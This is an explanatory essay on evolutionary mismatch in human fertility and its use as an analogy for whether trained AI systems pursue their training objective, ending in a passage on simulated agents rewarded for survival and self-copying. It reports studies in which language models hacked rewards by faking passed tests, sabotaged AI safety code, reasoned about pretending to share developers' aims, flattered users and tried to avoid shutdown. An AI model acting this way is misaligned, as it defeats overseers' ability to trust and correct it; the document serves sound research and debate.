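Raising fewer children could increase a person's fitness in some circumstances. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. They found that women who bore more children tended to have children who were less successful at surviving and reproducing. If something similar held in modern societies, a small family with good schooling and an inheritance might have more descendants than a large one within a few generations. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies of this possibility relied on theory instead of data about what people did.

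Two anthropologists at the University of New Mexico set out to collect such data. They planned to interview 750 Anglo and Hispanic men in Albuquerque, according to their grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. The men were to be over 50, an age by which most men have finished having children. In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues published results from Albuquerque showing that men who had grown up in small families did not have higher fitness than men from large ones.

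*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. Earlier studies, including the one of men in Albuquerque, had followed only one generation of offspring, and Goodman and colleagues regarded the earlier samples as smaller and possibly biased.

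Children did benefit from growing up in small families. People whose parents had one or two children scored a third of a standard deviation higher at school than those whose parents had seven or more. Their incomes were a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. Some of these advantages lasted into their grandchildren's generation.

The advantages did not lead to more descendants. To compare families whose younger generations were still having children, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, and weighted that number by relatedness. For example, a grandchild expected to have two more children added 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to a person's score. Among both richer and poorer families, the score rose almost in a straight line with the person's own number of children (correlation 0.84), with no sign of levelling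 off in the largest families. Participants averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than would have maximised their descendants.

Growing up in a small family didn't help either. People whose parents had seven or more children scored slightly higher (0.12 standard deviations) than those whose parents had one or two.

By 2009, people from higher-status families had fewer great-grandchildren than people from poorer ones, although they had similar numbers of grandchildren. Goodman and colleagues traced the difference to age at first birth, which was more than a year later in the higher-status families for two generations. Counting great-grandchildren could therefore have given a misleading answer. Where people have too few children to replace themselves, shorter generations may only bring a family line to an end sooner.

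Wealth might still protect a family in rare disasters, much as a small clutch protects a great tit's line in bad years. The study can't rule this out, because Sweden had no famine or invasion between 1915 and 2009. But someone with four children ended up with roughly twice the descendants of someone with two. To cancel that lead, a disaster would have to leave the larger family's descendants with less than half the smaller family's chance of survival. Goodman and colleagues also caution that they studied one generation from one part of one country and had no genetic data. Theoretical models support the claim that small families maximise long-run descendants, but the direct evidence from both Albuquerque and Uppsala goes against it.

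### Wealth and status as stand-ins for fitness

Another reply accepts that people don't maximise fitness today but holds that they pursue something that used to lead to it. Goodman and colleagues note that richer and higher-status men had more children in a range of pre-industrial societies. A desire for status would then have worked as a proximate goal, like a taste for sweet fruit.

The relationship has since become less reliable. In the early stages of Sweden's fertility decline, the upper and middle classes had many fewer children than unskilled workers. But among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children. Women with higher incomes had fewer children than other women in the earlier of these cohorts, but more in the later ones.

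These recent figures don't show that rich Swedes maximise fitness. A man with three children may have more than his poorer neighbour and still have far fewer than he could afford to raise. A test for maximisation has to compare the number of children he has with the number that would give him the most descendants, which is well above the average in the Uppsala data.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) attribute the change to the rising value of education. When wages depend on schooling, preparing each child for adult life costs more. Falling mortality and the appeal of consumer goods give people further reasons to delay and limit births, and better-paid jobs for women mean they give up more income when they spend time on children. Wealth no longer leads to more children, and people end up with more wealth and fewer children than would maximise their fitness. An earlier version, *An Evolutionary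 Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, tested parts of this account on a national sample and on the Albuquerque men, but did not present the results as definitive.

The Uppsala study gives some support to the idea that parents limit their families so that their children can compete for good positions. Having few siblings helped children most in families that already had high status, where parents could presumably add private advantages to what the state provided. Nobody asked the parents what they wanted, so the study doesn't show whether this was their aim.

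### Minds adapted to past conditions

The broader idea is evolutionary mismatch, in which a tendency that raised fitness in past conditions lowers it in new ones. *When parental care hurts* (2025) reports that evolutionary social scientists now largely agree that it applies to modern parenting. Our ancestors' children needed fairly few resources, gained little from long training and often died young. In rich societies, children are expensive, employers reward advanced schooling, and almost all children survive. An inherited tendency to invest more in each child when the child gains more from it then leads to very small families.

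*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* puts more weight on rivalry. Crowded cities, inequality and displays of wealth in the media may convince people that they have fallen behind, so they put off children while they study, earn and save. In a third version, relatives may encourage one another to have children more than unrelated people do. Because modern people spend much of their time with unrelated friends and colleagues, the norms that spread among them would gradually favour smaller families.

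All three accounts fit the decline in births, which makes it hard to choose between them. The rivalry account is especially flexible because it assumes that animals breed more when resources are plentiful, yet attributes low fertility in rich countries to perceived scarcity. To test it, researchers would need to measure that perception separately from family size. The evidence that modern fertility falls short of the fitness maximum is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

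### Whether selection has had time to act

If some people inherit a stronger desire for children, their descendants should gradually become more common. Fertility has been falling for little more than a century in many rich countries. Henneberg and Rühli (2026) judge in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* that this was too short for directional selection to change people's biological ability to reproduce.

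A simple calculation suggests how long a change in desires would take. Suppose 1% of people have a tendency that gives them 10% more surviving children than everyone else, and their children always inherit it. People with the tendency would make up half of the population after about 48 generations, or some 1,300 years. With a 50% advantage, it would take about 11 generations, or 300 years. Real inheritance is less exact, so the change would be slower.

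This reply explains why the mismatch persists, but it concedes that people aren't maximising fitness now. It also depends on conditions staying the same long enough for selection to act. Henneberg and Rühli expect a different biological change in the meantime. They argue that the balance between mutation and selection has shifted within a few generations, that this is making it harder for people to conceive, and that more people will come to depend on reproductive technology. The difficulty in conceiving would lower fertility further, even among couples who want large families.

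### Where fitness predicts behaviour

Fitness is a useful guide to decisions that animals have faced in much the same form for thousands of generations, such as how many eggs to lay, though the biologist has to choose the right measure of fitness and know how much conditions vary from year to year. Fitness is a weaker guide to choices between gambles, where the way animals perceive and remember quantities explains more of the results. In modern human societies, it can help explain why people want status or well-educated children, but it does not correctly predict how many children they have.

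Sterelny offers a reason why people have become harder to describe as fitness maximisers. Foragers in small groups plan hours, days or perhaps a week ahead. Subsistence farmers wait months for a harvest, and people today pay for degrees and pensions that bring returns decades later. People today also deal with strangers through institutions and formal rules, whereas their ancestors relied on personal affection and dislike. He suggests that the behavioural ecologist's model suits the older way of life and the economist's model suits the newer one.

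He doesn't think one of these models has to be true of people in general. A model is useful if it resembles its subject in the respects that matter for a particular question, and two incompatible models can resemble the same subject in different respects. Behavioural ecologists, for example, have had some success in explaining apparently wasteful food taboos as sensible responses to the options people had. The same kind of model may fail badly when applied to a couple in Uppsala deciding whether to have a third child.

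## Whether selecting for a goal produces agents that hold it

A bird that inherits a strong liking for food from hungry ancestors may keep gathering when food is plentiful, at a cost to its fitness. Some writers on AI safety see the same pattern in human beings and draw a warning about machines from it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at fitness.
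3. Training an AI resembles natural selection, because both processes keep whatever produces the right behaviour, without specifying what the agent should want.
4. So an AI may not aim at what its developers trained it for.

If this is right, it applies to a machine trained to survive and copy itself as much as to one trained to help people.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people carry out routines that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those routines help now. The essay is about biology and doesn't mention AI. His main example is the taste for sugar, which once led people to fruit and now leads them to chocolate. He compares a taste bud to a screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a different screw because the purpose of turning screws was only in the designer's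 head. He cites a 1992 essay by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a training process that searches for a program that scores highly on some objective. The program it finds might itself be an optimiser, which compares possible plans by an objective of its own. They called such a program a mesa-optimiser, and they called the problem of making its objective match the training objective "inner alignment". One of their examples was evolution, where natural selection is the search and the human brain is the optimiser it found.

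Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they ask why squirrels hoard nuts. They answer that squirrels didn't understand enough to plan for descendants, so selection kept the ones with an urge to hide nuts. This resembles Samuelson and Swinkels's account of why animals don't simply want descendants. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network slightly to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this method, too, to strengthen whatever mechanism is easiest to reach and works immediately.

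Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example. Suppose a chatbot learns from people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot that tries to help its users and one that tries to make them say it was helpful may earn the same ratings, so the training data don't distinguish between the two goals. They think current systems have ended up closer to the second. Chatbots do flatter users, but this could also be because raters preferred flattering answers. In that case the system learned exactly what the ratings rewarded, and the fault lay in the ratings.

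The book's argument requires a stronger conclusion than that an AI *may* not aim at its training objective. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what kept them healthy became large once they could make Oreos and Doritos. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the book's core argument as the claim that knowing how a mind was selected or trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. One can accept that trained goals sometimes drift but doubt that they will usually drift so far.

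### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that selection optimised humans for fitness. He imagines breeding 100 peppered moths for a light colour, starting with a gene variant for lightness that makes up 60% of the copies of the colour gene. He lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the light variant's share to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells, each original light copy leaves an average of 45 copies, and each dark copy 32.5.

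Those two figures are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured each colour. He was breeding the moths for lightness, so it would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness. The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

In nature, the trait that selection favours keeps changing. Birds overlooked light moths until factory soot blackened English cities, then overlooked dark ones, then light ones again once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria make both a poison and its antidote, which gives them an advantage over rivals without the antidote. When only immune bacteria are left, making the poison wastes energy, and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, after which making the poison becomes an advantage again.

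Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to aim at the particular things selection favoured, such as keeping their children alive, rather than at fitness itself. People mostly do aim at those things. He adds that AI developers can keep their training criterion constant, for example by always rewarding the correct label for a picture. If anything, then, an AI's goals should match its training criterion more closely than human goals match fitness.

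He is right that fitness is a measure, but the argument can be restated to allow for this. Selection favoured certain drives because of their effects in ancestral conditions, and the drives have outlasted those effects. Some drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, also specify very little about what to do. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease. When people learned how diseases spread, the same drives led them to wipe out smallpox, using methods and institutions that their ancestors had never tried. The outcome was good, but it shows that an unchanged drive can lead to entirely new behaviour.

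Keeping the criterion constant removes only one source of mismatch. The definition of a win at Go never changes, but a program that learns by playing copies of itself will earn rewards for a trick that beats weak opponents only until its opponents learn the defence. The program may also end up with a collection of good habits instead of the general goal of winning. The chatbot's raters could apply the same standard every day and still fail to distinguish helpfulness from flattery.

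### Whether people aim at fitness

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares defends the second premise with thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that promotes reproduction more effectively. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Or suppose they offer to kill you and use your atoms to build a being devoted to spreading your genes. Most people would find this abhorrent, though it would be an excellent offer for someone who cared only about fitness. Soares also doubts that parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

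These cases rely on intuition, and Soares admits one could reasonably argue that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise fitness, because selection would already have made it. But the premise doesn't rest on intuition alone, since people in rich countries have far fewer children than would maximise their number of descendants.

Sotala thinks that contraception, the usual example, is a poor one. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraceptives. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have small families, while farmers, for whom children are an asset, tend to have large ones. On this view, people inherited a way of weighing children against other things that still works as it always did. Rich societies may have moved back towards the foragers' pattern, an idea he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. This usefully corrects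 the picture of a single desire for sex that suddenly stopped leading to children when contraception arrived. On his account, though, people still want several things besides children, and he doesn't show that their way of weighing them maximises fitness today.

Other critics look at the result instead of the motive. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by the number of copies of human genes. He estimates that this number is more than 10,000 times what one would expect for a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligent brains regularly turned against reproduction, we might find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that died out. He adds that some people consciously try to extend their bloodline, and that their genes would spread if everyone else stopped having children.

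Readers replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even if the total falls. A reader writing as TekhneMakre described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species a little with every copy. Suppose birds breed once and raise 1.2 daughters each before the gene appears. Carriers always raise 10% more daughters than non-carriers, but as the gene spreads, it reduces the number every bird raises, by 30% once all birds have it. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene takes over. By then each bird raises 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.92 daughters, and the population is shrinking.

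Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The second point is fair, but limited to how many humans exist, while the premise is about what each human wants. Only one technological species is known, which is also too few to tell whether such species usually prosper.

Katja Grace goes further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023). She suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. Humanity might spread to other galaxies and last a very long time, so it could be doing extremely well by this standard, even though its urges date from about 200,000 BC. Critics objected that she had described the success of a group, and that selection can favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction.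 One of them also pointed out that evolution's record doesn't determine how to score new cases. Everything in the past fits both selection for copies of DNA and selection for copies of any hereditary material, but if our descendants replaced their DNA with some other material, they would fail by the first criterion and succeed by the second.

### Whether training resembles natural selection

The third premise has drawn the most technical criticism. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution worked on two levels, whereas developers train an AI on one. Selection changes the genome slightly once per generation. Between those changes, each animal's brain learns by itself, and almost everything it has learned is lost when the animal dies. A brain that makes only two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Selection therefore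 had very little control over what each brain learned.

Pope explains the sudden rise of human technology in the same way. Once people could pass knowledge to their children, some of it began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived into the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome. Soares and others had used this history to predict a "sharp left turn" in AI, a jump in a system's ability after which its earlier safety training no longer constrains it. To repeat that history, Pope says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose goals did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps. He still thinks that AI could improve very quickly by other routes, such as doing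 AI research.

He also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. A person who grows up among foragers and one who grows up in a modern city both learn throughout their lives, from different experiences. Pope regards them as two training runs of the same system, so a difference in their values doesn't show what happens when one trained system is put in new conditions. This argument works well for learned values, such as a taste for opera, but less well for the taste for sweetness, because nobody has to learn to like sugar, and the genes behind that liking did stay the same while conditions changed.

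Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, many thousands of times, which makes it more like learning within a lifetime than like selection on genes. Alex Turner pointed out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in such a process strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent need not come to want the reward itself. For example, someone can refuse a drug because they expect it to be intensely rewarding. Turner's account is less alarming than Yudkowsky's, but both separate what a training process reinforces from what the agent ends up wanting.

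Yudkowsky and Soares accept many of these differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and selection can add only a little information each generation. Gradient descent can add far more information to a model from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations.

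They find this worrying. Our ancestors needed to look honest and friendly before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie. A small genome can't encode complete instructions for lying, so selection sometimes produced people who really cared about honesty, which was simpler. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation, so it has less need of such a shortcut. A system can also predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

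The difference in capacity also helps developers. Unlike a squirrel, a language model can explain inclusive fitness, honesty and its developers' stated aims, so training can in principle connect its behaviour to those ideas. Developers also choose the tasks and rewards, so training resembles breeding more than natural selection. Breeders have produced dogs that rarely attack people, though a gentle dog might not want what is best for humanity if it became far more intelligent than its owner. The comparison with evolution therefore can't settle how trained systems generalise, and experiments on those systems are better evidence.

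### Experiments on learned goals

In an early demonstration, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a simple video game to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents still jumped over obstacles skillfully, but they had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

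Later work has studied reward hacking, in which language models learn to exploit a flaw in their reward. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua, Jan Betley and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a crude scoring method rather than to be good. They trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate the examples. The models went on to cheat in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also sometimes talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, although the examples contained nothing like this.

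These models learned by imitation, which is unlike selection. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic used a process closer to selection in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by trial and error on real coding tasks that they knew could be cheated. One way to cheat was to end a program early with a signal that made failed tests appear to have passed.

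At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning in half of the responses involved pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks it did by itself.

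In another version, the training instructions included a line saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The models in both versions had the same reward and took the same shortcuts to get it, but their dispositions differed greatly. This supports the claim that a reward doesn't by itself determine what an agent learns to pursue.

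The result gives less support to the comparison with evolution. The effect probably arose because the model had already read a great deal of human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things. Telling the model that cheating was allowed broke that association. Squirrels had no comparable prior learning when evolution shaped them. The researchers also made cheating easy to discover, so the percentages don't indicate how often ordinary training would go wrong. Because one sentence made so much difference, the result also supports the view that developers can influence what their systems learn.

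Some philosophers would deny that these models had goals at all. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that real desire requires a body whose physical activity directly drives its thinking, so a simulated agent on a digital computer lacks it. He takes reward hacking to be a symptom of this lack, such as when a cleaning robot that earns reward when its sensors register no mess avoids looking at untidy rooms. But the robot's behaviour doesn't favour his theory over others, because any effective optimiser would exploit a reward that depends on what its sensors register, whether or not it had real desires.

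### Selecting or training for survival and copying

A designer might want machines that value their own survival and copying, and so keep the designs that last longest and multiply most. Several of the objections are no longer convincing in this case. Sotala's argument relied on developers holding the criterion constant, but selection for survival and copying favours different traits as conditions change, just as it favoured light moths and then dark ones. In a market, it might favour a household robot with a pleasant voice one year and one with a cheap battery the next. By his reasoning, the robots should end up with those traits and have no particular interest in being copied.

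If each robot learns for itself, and the designer intervenes only by choosing which designs to copy, the process has the two levels that Pope blames for the gap between human values and fitness, so a similar gap could develop in the robots. The designer could avoid the two levels by using gradient methods to reward each robot directly for every day it runs and every copy it makes. The robot might then learn to value those things, or something that accompanied them throughout training.

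It is especially hard to check whether an agent values survival for its own sake. One reader replied to Grace that staying alive and spreading through the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that humans want to do both. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is clean floors has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't clean them once it has broken down. A designer who watched it avoid damage and recharge on time could easily conclude that it valued survival for its own sake.

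Copying gives a better test, because it doesn't serve every goal. Suppose a robot has come to want battery charge, and each new copy of it brought an extra charging station during training. The robot would make copies eagerly. If the designer then stopped supplying the extra stations, each copy would compete with the robot for power, and it would have a reason to stop copying itself. A robot that valued copies for themselves would keep making them as long as it could. The two robots would behave the same way and earn the same score until the designer separated the copies from the charge, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level.

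## Artificial agents rewarded for surviving and copying themselves

A designer who wants a machine to value its own survival and the number of its copies can try writing both into its reward function. Some researchers have done this with simulated agents, and others have let a population of agents evolve its own rewards. The experiments used small artificial worlds, but the agents' behaviour is the most direct evidence there is about proposal 1.

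### Rewards that evolve

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived in a simulated world of plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited two neural networks, one that controlled its actions and one that rated its situation. The rating network stayed fixed for life and served as the agent's reward function, so the agent learned to act in ways that led to higher ratings.

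An agent whose judging network favoured being near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die young, so such networks would tend to disappear even though nobody told the agents that carnivores were bad. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) returns to the idea, combining agents that learn from rewards with a simplified evolutionary process.

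In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward function would serve an agent best, a question that Singh, Lewis and Barto had raised in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separated the reward from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life and which the agent never sees. They gave the agent one candidate reward function, let it learn for a lifetime in each of many environments, and averaged the fitness of those lives. After repeating this for the other candidates, they kept the one with the highest average:

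best reward function = the candidate that maximises the expected value of F(life)

Here F is the fitness function, and the life is the one the agent leads when it learns from that candidate reward. One of the candidates rewards the agent directly for fitness as it gains it. The best reward can therefore never do worse than the fitness-based one, and the experiments tested whether it could do better.

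### A bird that needed to like novelty

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird plans its moves using a model of the world that it learns from experience. The model is flawed because it includes only the bird's present position and sensations, and not where the bird has just been. Singh and colleagues tried rewards that combined eating with novelty. They measured the novelty of an action as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately scores 0, and repeating it after ten steps scores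 0.9.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| No reward (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward ate about one worm in its life. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, but no worm could return to that corridor until the bird had eaten one elsewhere. A bird that moved at random did much better because it kept exploring. The best reward made the bird search the corridors systematically, and its small weight on eating led the bird to eat the worms it found.

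This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, which Singh and colleagues quote, that only an animal that fully understood the world should want nothing but descendants. The love of novelty made up for a defect in this particular bird. An agent with enough time and a full view of its surroundings could learn the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward.

A short life can have the same effect as a poor memory. In another experiment, an agent had to find two boxes, open them and eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalised a half-open box less than ordinary hunger (−0.01 compared with −0.05). The agent therefore learned where the boxes were and how to open them while they were still empty, so it was ready when the food arrived.

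Singh and colleagues defined fitness in these experiments as the number of meals eaten, as a stand-in for reproductive success. The results concern how to make an agent achieve a given objective, and they would apply equally if that objective were clean floors.

### Rewarding survival alone

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, worked out a reward for an agent whose only aim is to stay alive. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving that step:

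reward = ln P(alive at the next step)

A 99% chance gives a reward of about −0.01, and a 67% chance gives −0.40. Logarithms suit this purpose because adding them corresponds to multiplying the chances. An agent that faces a 90% chance of survival twice has an 81% chance of surviving both times, and its two rewards of −0.105 add up to ln 0.81.

Yoshida tested the reward on an agent with a battery that lost one percentage point of charge per step. One object in its world added five points, and eating another halved its chance of survival. The agent was safest at 60% charge and in danger when the battery was flat or full. Yoshida reports that the agent learned to survive.

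The reward differs slightly from the goal, because a learning algorithm maximises the average logarithm of the chance of survival, while the agent's actual chance of survival depends on the average of the chances themselves. Suppose one plan always gives a 50% chance of survival, and another gives 90% or 20% with equal odds. The second plan is better for survival, with an average chance of 55%. But its average reward is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first, so the agent would choose the first. Yoshida accounts for this by treating the reward as a lower bound on the logarithm of the true chance.

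An agent of this kind has no incentive to copy itself. It resembles a sterile animal that lives for 20 years but has a lifetime reproductive success of zero.

### Counting living relatives

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded each agent directly for the survival and spread of its genes. They did this to avoid having to evolve a reward function while also training agents on it.

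Let h(i, j) be the proportion of genes at which agents i and j match. It is 1 for exact copies and 0 for agents with no genes in common. While agent i is alive, its reward at each step is

Σ h(i, j), added up over every living agent j, including i itself.

When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for all the relatives that will be alive after its death, with later steps counting for less. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent with three exact copies that will live indefinitely receives a final reward of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which adds up to 30. If the agent also lived indefinitely, its future rewards would add up to 40. Dying therefore loses it 10, the same amount it would lose if one of the copies died, so its own life counts for no more than the life of any copy.

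The agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid, starting with five founders that had different genes. They ate one unit of food per step, could breed between the ages of 5 and 40, and died of old age at about 50. An agent could attack its neighbours, and if it killed one, it took half of the victim's food. In the main version, each child was an exact copy of its parent. An agent of breeding age with more than 20 units of food had a child automatically as soon as a square beside it was empty. The agents therefore decided where to go and whom to attack, but not whether to copy themselves.

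As training went on, their behaviour passed through four stages:

1. The agents learned to find enough food to survive, and to attack any other agent they met.
2. They gathered more food and began to have children. Relatives now met more often, so violence within families reached its highest level and the average lifespan fell.
3. They stopped attacking their relatives as often, and the average lifespan reached its peak.
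4. Old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. The population grew, although the average lifespan fell.

The last of these habits was advantageous because of the rules. Suppose an agent aged 45 has 12 units of food, and a young relative has 15. If the young agent eats the old one, it gains 6 units and can have a child at once. The old agent gives up about five steps of life, while the child may live for 50. The young agent might have found the extra food by itself, but in a crowded world this could take a long time.

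Abrantes and colleagues checked this by preventing one family's members from attacking one another. The family ended up smaller than it did without this restriction. The same test on agents from before the fourth stage had the opposite result, which suggests that those agents had not yet learned to use cannibalism to their family's advantage.

Each agent could sense how closely a neighbour matched it genetically and how large its own family was, so the agents had to learn how to use this information, not how to identify their relatives. The stages were clearest with a modified reward that counted the food relatives collected. They also appeared with the original reward, but less smoothly. In one run, some families learned much faster than others, and the population was disrupted twice when the slower ones caught up. Abrantes and colleagues named these episodes the First and Second Family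 Wars.

They also compared their method with a standard evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole lives and ignores individual steps. The families it produced moved diagonally around the world in a line. This worked well enough when only one family was left, because each square had time to regrow its food. When the two kinds of family shared a world, those trained on the kin reward quickly drove the others to extinction. The comparison was a little unfair to the evolutionary algorithm, which wasn't designed for opponents that keep learning.

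In a second version, agents had 32 genes and needed a mate to reproduce. Strangers were dangerous to approach, but an agent that wandered off might never find a mate again. The trained agents seemed to solve this problem by gathering in one region of the map when they were old enough to breed.

The kin reward leads an agent to maximise the expected number of its relatives. In a changing environment, a type that does this may accept shared gambles that reduce its long-run growth, as the risky birds did when the weather affected them all. Abrantes and colleagues proposed a different reward for future work, the logarithm of the ratio of the current kin count to the previous one. If a family grows from 2 members to 3 and then to 6, the two rewards are ln 1.5 and ln 2, which add up to ln 3, the logarithm of its total growth. The logarithmic reward would penalise bad years as the geometric mean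 does.

### Helping agents with similar genes

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) starts from a very broad definition of fitness as the stability of a piece of information. By this definition, a diamond is fit because its structure lasts, and a gene is fit because it copies itself before anything destroys it.

Their experiments used a simple game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each encounter, an agent can pay a cost, c, to give its opponent a larger benefit, b. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will never help, although both would be better off if both did. Rosseau and colleagues added the opponent's payoff to the agent's reward, weighted by genetic similarity:

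inclusive reward = own payoff + h(i, j) × opponent's payoff

Helping changes this reward by h × b − c, so it raises the reward when h × b is greater than c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness.

In the first experiment, each of 64 agents had a different sequence of six genes, each with two variants. The agents could recognise individual opponents but couldn't see their genes. They learned to help the opponents that were similar enough for helping to increase their inclusive reward. For example, if the opponent gains twice what the helper loses, then under the formula an agent should help anyone who matches it at four or more of the six genes, which is 21 of the other 63 agents. Without the inclusive reward, no agent learned to help.

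In the second experiment, the agents couldn't tell their opponents apart. They lived in eight communities of eight, and all members of a community had the same three genes. Each agent had nine neighbours on average, some from other communities. Agents helped more when most of their neighbours came from their own community and when the benefit was large compared with the cost, as the formula predicts. If five of an agent's nine neighbours come from its own community, the average similarity of all nine to the agent is about 0.75, and helping is worthwhile if the benefit is at least 1.34 times the cost. If only one does, the average is about 0.49, and the benefit must be at least twice the cost.

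These results show that agents can learn to do what the reward favours, but they don't show that selection would favour the same behaviour. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so it is zero for strangers, but the similarity used here has no such adjustment. Two random sequences of two-variant genes match at half their positions, so these agents gave strangers' payoffs half the weight of their own. The game also avoided a known problem with adding a share of the partner's whole payoff. This method gives the right answer when costs and benefits are fixed, as they are here, but it gave the wrong answer for the half-siblings that hunted in pairs.

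### Longevity, replication and combined rewards

Rosseau and colleagues then proposed three rewards for richer worlds in which agents move, eat, fight and breed. All three rewards use the same measure of similarity.

The longevity reward counts the distinct sets of genes, or genotypes, that are alive at step t, however many agents carry each one:

Longevity(t) = Σ h(i, g), over every distinct genotype g alive at step t

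The combined reward counts every living agent:

Combined(t) = Σ h(i, j), over every agent j alive at step t

The replication reward counts births as gains and deaths as losses, weighted by similarity:

Replication(t) = Σ h(i, j), over agents alive at step t, − Σ h(i, j), over agents alive at step t − 1

The two sums in the replication reward are the combined rewards at step t and at the step before. Any agent that is alive at both steps appears in both sums and cancels out, which leaves the births and deaths. Therefore

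Replication(t) = Combined(t) − Combined(t − 1)

The table gives an invented example. The agent that receives the rewards belongs to type A, and type B matches type A at 60% of its genes.

| Step | Agents alive | Longevity | Combined | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 A | 1 | 1 | – |
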